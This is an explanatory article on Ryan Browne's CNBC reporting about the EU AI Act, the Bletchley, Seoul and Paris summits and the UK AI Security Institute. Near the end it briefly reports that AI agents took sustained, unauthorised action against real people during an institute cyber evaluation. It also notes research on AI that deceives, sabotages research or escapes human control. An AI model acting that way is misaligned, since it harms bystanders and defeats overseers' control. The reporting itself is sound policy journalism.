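# Ryan Browne's CNBC reporting on European AI regulation and the AI safety summits

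## Who is Ryan Browne, and how did he choose stories and sources?

Ryan Browne is a technology journalist who worked in London for CNBC, the American business news channel and website, from 2017 until September 2025. He covered financial technology, video games, European technology companies, and artificial intelligence, including governments' attempts to regulate it. During his time at CNBC, the European Union passed the AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence, and governments held the first international AI safety summits.

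Browne started at CNBC as an intern. He also interned at The Week, a news magazine, and the Newham Recorder, a local paper in east London, and he has a degree from the University of Westminster. These details come from *Tech reporter Browne departing CNBC* (Roush, 2025), a short notice published on 26 September 2025 on Talking Biz News, a website about business journalism. The notice lists no new employer, and it remains unclear where Browne went next.

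CNBC refused access to its pages, so nothing here is based on Browne's own articles. The evidence is what he said about his work, what conference organisers and trade publications wrote about him, and research on AI news in general. A CNBC story about AI in Europe is not necessarily his. Two months after he left, CNBC hired Kai Nicol-Schwarz from the startup publication Sifted to cover technology across Europe and the Middle East (Roush, 2025, *CNBC hires Nicol-Schwarz as a tech reporter in Europe*). A story can be attributed to Browne only if it carries his byline (the line naming its author) or an independent source names him as the author.

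Two conference biographies describe Browne's beat. London Tech Week's *Ryan Browne* lists his focus as "fintech, regulation, video games, and AI". MWC Barcelona's *Ryan Browne*, written for the mobile industry's trade show, lists corporate news in Europe first, and later digital policy, the "opportunities and threats posed by artificial intelligence", fintech and the business of games. AI regulation was one subject among several, and neither biography indicates how much of his time it took. His two sessions at London Tech Week in June 2024 were a fireside chat on "The Digitization of Everything" and a panel on the future of gaming.

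London Tech Week credits him with two scoops, both about investors. One was the exit of a founding partner of Hoxton Ventures, a venture capital firm. The other was the Series C funding round (a later-stage sale of shares to investors) of Synthesia, an AI company backed by the chipmaker Nvidia. He also led CNBC's coverage of its list of the world's top fintech companies, compiled with the data firm Statista, and a video series explaining cryptocurrency to a general audience. MWC Barcelona names three of his interviewees who ran large technology companies: Nikolay Storonsky of Revolut, Sebastian Siemiatkowski of Klarna and Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. He also interviewed Prince Constantijn of the Netherlands. Biographies of this kind are promotional, and their details will have been chosen to impress a conference audience. They are better evidence of how Browne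 and CNBC presented the job than of his everyday work.

### What he told publicists

Browne described his method most fully in an interview with Cole Garry of SBS Communications, aimed at public relations people who wanted to know how to get Browne's attention. Roush (2024) published an excerpt on 17 October in *How CNBC tech reporter Browne approaches his beat*.

Browne's first advice was to look at his author page, see what he was writing, and work out what he was missing. "I will always be more focused on the bigger tech companies", he said, naming Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple and OpenAI. In Europe that usually meant the larger fintech companies, such as Klarna, Revolut, Monzo and Starling Bank. He liked emerging technologies, especially how the biggest companies were using them. He generally preferred companies with revenue above £100m.

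Browne was less likely to read a pitch from a small or early-stage startup, but he allowed exceptions. A startup would probably interest him if it was doing something "genuinely groundbreaking", if it was doing it in a way nobody else was, or if it had attracted money or a partnership from a large technology or enterprise company. He thought such backing made the story slightly more interesting for CNBC's readers. He conceded that the revenue rule could not always hold, especially for startups.

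A company can meet Browne's criteria in roughly three ways: size, novelty, or a connection to a large company. Synthesia fits the third well because Nvidia backs it, so a story about its funding round is also indirectly about one of the largest companies in the world. Novelty is the loosest criterion, since nearly every startup's publicist will call the product groundbreaking and the reporter has to decide whether it is.

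No source compares Browne's pitches with the articles that came out of them, so the effect of such a filter on the range of voices in a story can only be inferred. It probably favors executives of large companies, the investors who back startups and the publicists who work for both. Small companies are at a disadvantage, even when a law affects them more than it affects Google because a fixed compliance cost takes up more of a small budget. So are university researchers and digital rights groups, which have no revenue to compare with the £100m and may have no publicist.

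The AI Act shows where this could matter. Part of the law covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many kinds of task. Google, Meta and OpenAI all make them, so a reporter who starts from the largest companies will hear a good deal about that part. Another part covers high-risk systems, meaning AI in uses that the law lists as needing strict controls, such as education or biometrics. A pupil whose exam is marked by an AI system has no press office, so a reporter has to seek that pupil out.

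The £100m figure is limited evidence of how Browne chose stories. He used it to filter unsolicited pitches, which are only one source of stories, and he was talking to the people who send them. It has no bearing on whether he rang a regulator, read a draft law or asked an academic for comment, and officials rarely need a publicist's email to get into a story about their own legislation. His invitation to point out what he was missing also suggests that the list wasn't closed.

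Katrina Bishop, a supervising editor at CNBC in Europe, expresses similar preferences to Browne's in Roxhill Media's *How to pitch your next story to CNBC*, an undated guide for publicists. She describes an online audience drawn mainly from the business world, a news team that always looks for a business angle, and a growing appetite for stories on chips and AI. She also asks for expert commentators who are not white, middle-aged men, so at least one editor thought the usual pool of sources was too narrow. She advises publicists not to offer the digital team interviews with the heads of big companies, because it would pass them to the broadcast side. This suggests that online reporters did not control how some of the most prominent voices on CNBC reached the audience.

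### What studies of AI news have found

After choosing a story, a reporter has to frame it, which means choosing which aspects of the event to put first and so what the event appears to be about. Suppose a company delays a chatbot in Europe and blames the AI Act. One reporter leads with the lost revenue and the gap with the United States, while another leads with the privacy problem that the company had not fixed. Both stories can be accurate and contain the same facts, but readers will come away with different ideas of whether the law is working.

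Several groups of researchers have measured how news organisations frame AI and whom they quote, but none measured Browne's own work. Their results describe the kind of coverage that surrounded it and give a rough idea of what to expect from a business reporter.

The British evidence on sources is old. For the Reuters Institute's 2018 factsheet *An Industry-Led Debate*, Oxford researchers examined eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream UK outlets and found that most articles were shaped by industry concerns. A third of articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, according to the institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. That was nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial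 Intelligence* found a larger imbalance in the New York Times, where 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. The newspaper typically used industry insiders as experts on what a technology could do and tended to present academics and campaigners as sceptics, whatever the substance of their claims.

If these general newspapers leaned this heavily on industry, a business outlet probably leaned at least as heavily, though neither study tested that. By contrast, when Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) read 74 Swedish opinion articles on AI for *Setting the AI Agenda*, they found that academics had written 31, people from companies 15 and politicians 14. Academics evidently had plenty to say and could choose to write an opinion piece, but a news story usually starts with a reporter deciding whom to call.

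Business stories also tend to be more positive about AI. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) classed 66% of articles on generative AI as neutral and 28% as positive, and stories about business and corporate technology were more positive than those about regulation and security. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) cites an earlier Dutch study by Vergeer that found business newspapers generally more favourable to AI than national newspapers.

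For the newest study of this kind, *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) collected 12,924 articles from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, of which 8,924 were mainly about AI. They had two language models state the moral of each story. The models gave cautionary morals to North American articles more often than to the others, by 15.1 percentage points. Most of that gap arose because North American coverage was more negative in general, and it shrank to 5.0 points once the researchers adjusted for each article's tone. North American stories about AI were less likely to be negative than North American stories on other subjects.

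Within the North American articles, those involving finance, semiconductors, retail and healthcare were generally more positive about AI, and those involving politics were the most negative. Browne covered both fintech and regulation. If the same pattern held in London, his fintech stories would have been more positive about AI than his regulation stories, whatever he himself thought about it. That is a big assumption, since the sample contains no European outlet. The scoring also matters, because Piper and Pearman counted words such as "accountability", "safety" and "privacy" as signs of caution, and it is hard to write about an AI law without them.

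Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared 5,846 articles from 18 popular news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The share of articles with language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two people then judged what part AI played in 400 sentences containing such language, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the launch and about two thirds of those from after it. Company heads and political leaders also became more prominent.

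Allaham and colleagues are the better guide to the kinds of danger. They used a language model to pick out 12,385 articles reporting harms from AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in six countries. The model then sorted the harms into seven categories, and an article could fall into more than one. The British and American shares were as follows:

| Type of risk | UK outlets | US outlets |
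|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud, cyberattacks and disinformation | 38.0% | 31.1% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.8% | 37.4% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Failures and limits of AI systems | 18.9% | 20.1% |
| Misinformation | 18.4% | 19.5% |
| Privacy and security | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control over decisions | 10.9% | 9.2% |

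The two countries differ clearly only in the first row. The broad socioeconomic category includes job losses, races between AI developers and the failure of regulation to keep up, so much of what a business reporter would write about AI policy belongs there.

This study also comes closest to Browne's work, because 458 of its articles came from CNBC's website, the fifth-largest American contributor. Allaham and colleagues give no separate result for CNBC. They assigned articles to countries by website, so any of Browne's London reporting in the sample is in the American column rather than the British one.

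In another paper, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), the same three researchers, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, analysed 16,312 articles on AI's negative effects from 27 countries. Of these, 50.6% dealt with societal risks, especially economic ones and the use of AI to deceive people, and 32.9% with legal risks and risks to rights, such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risk, meaning human extinction or the loss of control over AI, appeared in 7.24% of articles worldwide and 9.0% of European ones. These shares are approximate. The language model did badly on several categories when the researchers checked it against 1,060 harms they had labelled by hand, and they reported only the six categories it detected reasonably well.

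Both samples exclude paywalled articles and end in October 2024, the month Browne's advice to publicists appeared. They don't cover his last eleven months at CNBC.

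## What did he report on European AI rules and companies?

Browne's clearest link to the AI Act is a story headlined "World's first major law for artificial intelligence gets final EU green light", published on 21 May 2024. That day the Council of the EU, where ministers from national governments vote, gave the law final approval. CNBC had covered the European Parliament's vote in March under a similar title, "World's first major act to regulate AI passed by European lawmakers", but citations of that story list no author. Browne may well have written other stories about the Act, but no usable record lists him as their author.

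The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, also calls the Act the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere. The word "final" is less accurate now, because the Parliament and the Council amended the law in July 2026 and moved some of its most important deadlines.

### How the AI Act works

The Act resembles product safety law. It places duties on the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market (providers) and on the organisations that use them in their work (deployers). Companies outside Europe have to comply if they have users there. Systems only for military, national security or scientific research use are exempt.

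A company's obligations depend mainly on what its system is for. The Commission describes four levels of risk, and the top level consists of nine banned practices. They include social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personal characteristics, and building facial recognition databases by scraping images from the internet or CCTV. Employers and schools may not use AI to read people's emotions. Police may not use it to identify people in public places in real time, except in cases such as a terrorist threat.

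The ninth ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who have not consented. Under the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider may not sell a tool intended for this purpose. A provider also may not sell a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the safeguards against them are inadequate. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make the prohibited material, so a design studio that makes ordinary pictures with a badly protected generator does not break it.

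The next category, high-risk systems, includes AI used in areas the law lists, such as education, employment, credit, policing, border control and the courts. It also includes safety components of products that already have their own safety rules, as in robot-assisted surgery. The 2026 amendments narrowed this second group to components that their provider intends to prevent or reduce a danger to people or property, which leaves out AI that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient.

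Software that sorts job applications is a typical high-risk system. Before selling it, the provider will have to assess and reduce its risks, use data good enough to limit discrimination, and make the software keep logs so that someone can trace its results. The provider will also have to document how the system works, give employers clear information, allow for human oversight, and make the software accurate and secure. Once the software is in use, the employer will have to supervise it, and the provider will have to keep monitoring it and report serious incidents.

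This has two limits. Many providers can check their own compliance without an outside assessor, which some legal scholars think is too weak for systems that can deprive someone of a job or a loan. A provider can also conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though it belongs to a listed area. The provider is then exempt from the high-risk duties but must record its reasoning, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to the authorities if they ask.

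The third level requires transparency. People should know when they are talking to a chatbot, and providers of generative AI have to make its output identifiable as artificial. Deepfakes need a visible label, as does some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Everything else is minimal risk and carries no new duties. Most AI systems in Europe are in this group, including spam filters and the AI in video games.

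General-purpose AI models have their own rules because they have no single use to classify. A chatbot, for example, can screen job applicants, write a poem or plan a holiday. Lawmakers added the category in 2023, after ChatGPT had become popular. Providers of these models must supply technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with lighter requirements for open-source models. The law roughly identifies the most capable models as those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their providers must also test the models (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.

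The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities false or incomplete information. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €140 million for a banned practice, and a startup with a turnover of €5 million up to €350,000. Providers of general-purpose models face a separate maximum of €15 million or 3%, and the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

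### How the timetable changed

The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, according to the European Parliament's *EU AI Act*, an explainer for the public. Browne was at CNBC for every entry in the table below up to August 2025.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach agreement after three days of talks |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions |
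| 21 May 2024 | The Council gives its approval, and Browne's story appears |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force, with its duties to follow in stages |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models apply |
| 27 July 2026 | The amending law enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules apply, and the Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models |
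| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban applies, and generative systems already on the market in August must mark their output |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties apply to high-risk systems in the listed areas, such as employment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties apply to high-risk systems built into regulated products |

When Browne reported the Council's approval, the high-risk duties for the listed areas were due in August 2026. They have since been delayed by 16 months, and those for regulated products by a year. The immediate cause was a lack of technical standards. The Act states its requirements in general terms, such as "appropriate" human oversight, and relies on technical standards to specify what a company should build and what an inspector should check. The European Commission had asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to finish the standards by August 2025. They missed the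 deadline, and the Commission concluded that the high-risk rules could not start successfully without the standards. Many national authorities were not ready either.

The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and it became law just before the original deadline. Garrigues, a Spanish law firm, noted that the final text was published on 24 July 2026, with nine days left. Systems already on the market when the new dates arrive will be exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design later changes significantly. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and stays much the same could remain exempt indefinitely. Systems for public authorities don't get this exemption, but they have until August 2030 to comply.

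The National Law Review warned companies against treating the amendments as a general pause, and later events support this. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce their duties (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

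### Prince Constantijn and the fear of falling behind

Conferences gave Browne regular access to prominent people. London Tech Week lists Mobile World Congress, Money 20/20, Web Summit and Slush among the events where he represented CNBC. In June 2024, he interviewed Prince Constantijn of the Netherlands at Money 20/20, a fintech conference. The prince, a brother of the Dutch king, promotes the country's startups. They discussed the claim that Europe's approach to AI risks leaving it behind the United States and China.

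The prince's own reasoning cannot be reconstructed without a transcript, but many others have made the same claim. A common version is that Europeans keep inventing things, American companies turn them into large businesses, and Europe then writes rules that mainly hurt its own firms. Supporters often point to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. Companies with more data can build better services, which attract more users and so more data, and supporters argue that privacy rules kept European companies from catching up.

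The claim is that Europe is behind and that its approach to AI is one reason. It is easy to support the claim that Europe is behind, at least compared with the United States. Euronews (2026) describes Europe's AI sector as a fraction of the American one and puts AI adoption among EU businesses at around 13.5%.

The second part is harder to assess, but the dates in the table count against blaming the AI Act. None of its duties applied in June 2024, so the cost of complying with them could not explain a gap that already existed. The high-risk duties still don't apply. Companies may have spent money preparing for them, and some investors may have avoided Europe in anticipation, but those effects are weaker than the claim usually implies. Privacy law is a more plausible explanation for the older gap because it had applied for years. "Europe's approach" can cover both laws and much else, which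 makes the claim hard to refute or use.

The Act also binds American companies that sell in Europe. If OpenAI and a French competitor both offer a model there, both have to meet the duties for general-purpose models. The rules can still burden a European company more, because it probably makes more of its sales at home and compliance takes up a larger share of a smaller budget. Lawmakers tried to reduce the burden on smaller companies with lower maximum fines, simpler paperwork and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test systems under supervision.

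European officials go further and argue that good rules attract business. In Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026), Magnus Brunner, the EU commissioner for internal affairs and migration, disputed the idea that regulation stifles innovation. Europe hopes to attract investment with rules that may be stricter than elsewhere but are stable and the same in every member state. This is plausible, because a company that builds a recruitment tool would rather satisfy one law than 27, and a hospital or bank may be more willing to buy AI if it knows what the seller had to check. But Brunner was defending his own institution's policy, and the argument alone doesn't show that investment has followed.

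The events of 2026 weakened the part of this argument that rests on stability. A company that did everything needed to meet the August 2026 deadline for high-risk systems spent the money well before it had to, while a competitor that did nothing got another 16 months. Whatever the merits of the delay, it gives companies a reason to put off preparing for the next deadline.

In the preamble to the amending law, the EU concedes to the critics that companies faced "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". It attributes this to the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities, and leaves the purpose of the high-risk duties intact. So the best-supported complaint about the Act is that the EU set deadlines before companies could find out exactly how to meet them, which is a narrower claim than the one in the interview. It is not yet clear whether the duties themselves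 will hold back European companies, and there will be little direct evidence before December 2027.

An open letter to EU leaders argues that strict enforcement would help European companies, according to Uuk, whose newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Its signatories include The Future Society, two other civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. They want the Commission to use its full powers over the most capable models, up to fines and removal from the market. American companies make most of those models, so enforcement would probably burden them more than European developers. But it could also deprive European businesses of the best tools, hurting many more companies than it helps.

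The contrast between European rules and American innovation was still a standard way to frame the subject long after Browne's interview. In CSIS's *Inside Europe's AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli* (2025), an event at a Washington think tank, the host began by asking whether Europe was "only about regulation". Gundani-Charumbira (2026), in *How Wide is the Atlantic?*, summarised a conference that devoted half its programme to AI governance and narratives of this kind. The frame suits a business audience because it presents a long law as a race with winners and losers, but it has no obvious place for critics who think the Act is too weak. Amnesty International, for example, argued in March 2024 that the Act did too little to protect people, especially migrants and refugees, an objection that would stand even if Europe were winning.

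### Synthesia and Mistral

London Tech Week credits Browne with a scoop on Synthesia's Series C funding round, but gives neither its date nor the amount raised. It is the only story about a European AI company that an independent source credits to him. Synthesia is a British company whose software generates videos with artificial presenters. The AI Act applies to what it sells in the EU, even though Britain is not a member. Providers now have to make such videos identifiable as artificial, and the deadline for software already on the market in August 2026 passed on 2 December.

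There is no usable record of Browne writing a story about Mistral, a French developer of general-purpose AI models, although the company seems an obvious subject for his beat. Several frequently cited CNBC stories about Mistral have other reporters' bylines.

In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Orrick (2026), the law firm that advised Mistral, called this the largest equity funding round ever completed by a European technology company. Howcroft and Landauro of Reuters report that Mistral has more than 125 customers and is on track for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of the year. It is spending €4 billion on data centres in France and elsewhere in Europe, according to Euronews.

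Mistral raised this money 13 months after the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, so a European AI developer can still raise money under the Act. The company is still worth far less than OpenAI or Anthropic. Looser AI rules would not change its reliance on Nvidia's chips or on Microsoft to pay for some of its computing capacity.

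## How do the AI summits and UK policy he covered look now?

Published citations credit Browne with two CNBC stories about UK AI policy, but no usable record credits him with one about the summits themselves. According to the headline of the first, published on 12 June 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, was pitching the UK as the "home of A.I. safety regulation" while London bid to be the next Silicon Valley. The second, "Britain expands AI Safety Institute to San Francisco amid scrutiny over regulatory shortcomings", was published on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened. Editors often write headlines, so these are better evidence of what Browne covered than of how he covered it.

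Sunak's pitch has partly come true. Britain became a leading place to test AI models for dangerous abilities, but its governments have continued to rely on AI companies' cooperation.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Sunak's government held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit focused mainly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023).

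They accepted that these models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or because people failed to control them. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies in their own countries, support an international research network and meet again in 2024. They also gave developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

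Nearly every commitment left room to do very little, so a country could have kept its word by funding some research and sending a minister to the next summit. Countries would act "as appropriate", and their approaches could differ according to national circumstances. No government promised to pass a law, and they set no level of danger at which a developer would have to stop. They also provided for no inspector and no penalties.

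On the second day, a smaller group without China went a little further. In *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral backed testing frontier models before and after release. As its contribution, Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, whose first task was to have tests ready for the next generation of models.

Gill judged the summit a success in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a British think tank. He pointed to the testing agreement, the new institute, a scientific report led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the promise of more summits. He thought this package would have looked like the upper end of what was plausible two weeks earlier. He also noted that prime-time news had dwelt more on driverless cars and possible cancer cures than on machines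 making people obsolete, which Sunak would have counted as a win. But Gill called the summit's aims narrow, found Sunak's public conversation with Elon Musk oddly deferential, and suspected that British influence over AI had already peaked.

The technology site ITPro was much less impressed. Its article *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* complained that the declaration was non-binding and that governments were pursuing their own agendas. The US commerce secretary had used her opening remarks to announce an American safety institute. Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, predicted that the declaration would have no real effect on regulation. She saw more substance in the EU's AI Act, then still being negotiated, and in the documents the United States and the G7 had issued on 30 October. ITPro took it as a bad sign that Yi Zeng of the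 Chinese Academy of Sciences was still asking for an international network of safety institutes after the declaration had been signed.

Gill judged the summit by what a summit could plausibly achieve, while ITPro judged it by what regulation would require. Both judgements have held up fairly well. Six months later, the Seoul summit produced the network Yi wanted, and Bengio's report became a series that now includes the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Bennett was also right that the laws would come from elsewhere.

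Gill overstated the agreement on testing. He described an agreement for developers "to submit their models", but in the published statement the participants only recognised the importance of working together on tests. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of four major developers had not yet given the institute the pre-release access they had agreed to. Access improved later that year. The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, lists pre-release tests of an Anthropic model in November 2024 and an OpenAI model in December, both done with its American counterpart.

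### Seoul and the "kill switch"

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Companies made the most specific promises there. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Samsung, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

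AGORA (2024), an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the full text, which has eight numbered commitments. Under the first four, a company assesses a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. It explains what safeguards it will use to stay below those thresholds, and decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches one.

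Suppose a company decides it cannot accept a model that would help an untrained person make a biological weapon, then finds in testing that its new model would. The company can train the model to refuse these requests, filter what users ask, and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft. If the company judges the remaining risk to be below its threshold, it may go ahead. If no safeguard is good enough, it has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

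The other four commitments support this procedure. Companies promised to keep improving their methods, to make named people responsible and give them enough resources, and to report publicly on their work. They may withhold information that would increase the risk or reveal too much about their business, though they should share more with governments. They also have to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved. Each company had to publish its own safety framework by the next summit, in Paris.

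The company sets the threshold, runs or commissions the tests and decides whether the safeguards are enough. It should take advice on thresholds from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, but nobody outside the company has a veto. It can change its approach if it publicly explains why.

Some journalists called this a kill switch. Fortune's *Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch'* (Sloan, 2024) also invoked the Terminator films. SecurityWeek's *AI Companies Make Fresh Safety Promise at Seoul Summit* said that in extreme cases companies "will have to hit the kill switch" and stop developing or deploying their systems. The available records don't make clear whether Browne used the phrase.

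It does convey the most striking part of the agreement, which is that companies competing to build the most capable models accepted, at least on paper, that they might have to abandon one. "Voluntary risk management framework" would be more accurate, but few readers would guess from it that a company might have to stop developing a model.

But the companies agreed to follow a procedure that could end in a decision to stop, not to build a kill switch, which is a device that shuts down something already running. People would have to run tests, argue about the results and conclude that their own product was too dangerous to sell, possibly while a rival was about to release something similar. "Will have to" is also too strong for a voluntary promise. And developers cannot shut down copies of a model that other people run on their own computers, as they could with Meta's Llama 2, which was already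 freely available.

The Terminator comparison narrows the subject too. It suggests a machine turning on its makers, while the commitments cover severe risks in general, including a person using a model to do harm. In one respect the promise goes further than the phrase suggests, because it extends to not developing a model at all.

Sloan's article described the deal more carefully than its headline did. It explained that the kill switch was a policy of halting development, and that the agreement had no legal force, defined no thresholds and did not bind companies that had stayed away.

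The missing thresholds are still the main weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks that twelve developers published after Seoul and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. The companies could do much better using existing practices, since a developer that combined the best ones in the group would have scored 54%, three times the median.

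Governments had meant to help with this. At Seoul, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as AI helping people build biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. A common threshold would let an outsider hold two companies to the same standard, and would make it harder for a company to move its own threshold when a profitable model approached that limit.

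### Paris, February 2025

France called the third meeting the AI Action Summit, dropping "safety" from the name. It was much larger than Bletchley, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. It covered jobs, the environment and public uses of AI as well as dangerous models. Bengio's first full report was on the agenda, but investment attracted more attention. President Emmanuel Macron announced nearly €110 billion in private pledges for AI in France, and the European Commission launched a €200 billion investment initiative.

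The change had other causes besides the host's preferences. A few weeks earlier the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled one of OpenAI's best, and governments had begun to back their own AI companies. Macron wanted Europe to simplify its rules and catch up, and Browne had discussed a similar concern with Prince Constantijn the previous June. The US vice-president, JD Vance, warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity because it had done too little about the risks.

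Fifty-eight countries, including France, China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. British officials said the text lacked "practical clarity" and did not deal adequately with global governance and national security. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* raised the suspicion that Britain was following the United States in pursuing growth with little regulation. The official explanation was at least consistent with Britain's earlier emphasis on security, but the suspicion was hard to avoid because Britain had refused alongside the United States.

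India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, in February 2026.

### From safety to security

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had set up in April 2023 with £100 million. By May 2024, when Browne reported its expansion to San Francisco, it had more than 30 technical researchers. The new office put it close to many of the companies whose models it wanted to test.

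On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee chair, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team working with the Home Office. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow.

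Several journalists took the new name as a retreat. Meyer (2025) was headlined *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, and Computing expected the institute to give up work on bias and free speech. The institute's later work supports only part of this. Its blog posts since the change have no titles about bias or free speech, but many deal with AI systems that might deceive people, sabotage research or escape human control, which are central safety problems. The institute's work changed less than the new name suggests, since it was already testing for cyber, chemical and biological dangers in 2024.

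The institute's recent work includes a July 2026 comparison of the hacking abilities of closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a closed model becomes dangerously good at hacking, its developer can restrict access, but defenders may have only about half a year before criminals can download something similar. The comparison covered only cyber tasks, and the gap could be different for biology.

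In 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber evaluations. It has since tightened the security of its tests.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. They also warn that it depends on companies' goodwill, because it has no legal power to make them share a model. The EU can demand information from developers under the AI Act. Britain has chosen not to do the same, and in October 2026 the institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) still offered advice on good practice while "not seeking to mandate requirements". This voluntary approach probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, but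 it also allows a developer with something to hide to refuse.

AI safety has nevertheless returned to the centre of British politics. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, moved the institute into his own department. On 30 November he read part of a letter from the institute to a parliamentary committee. In it, the institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The institute also said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree in 2027 on keeping AI under human control.
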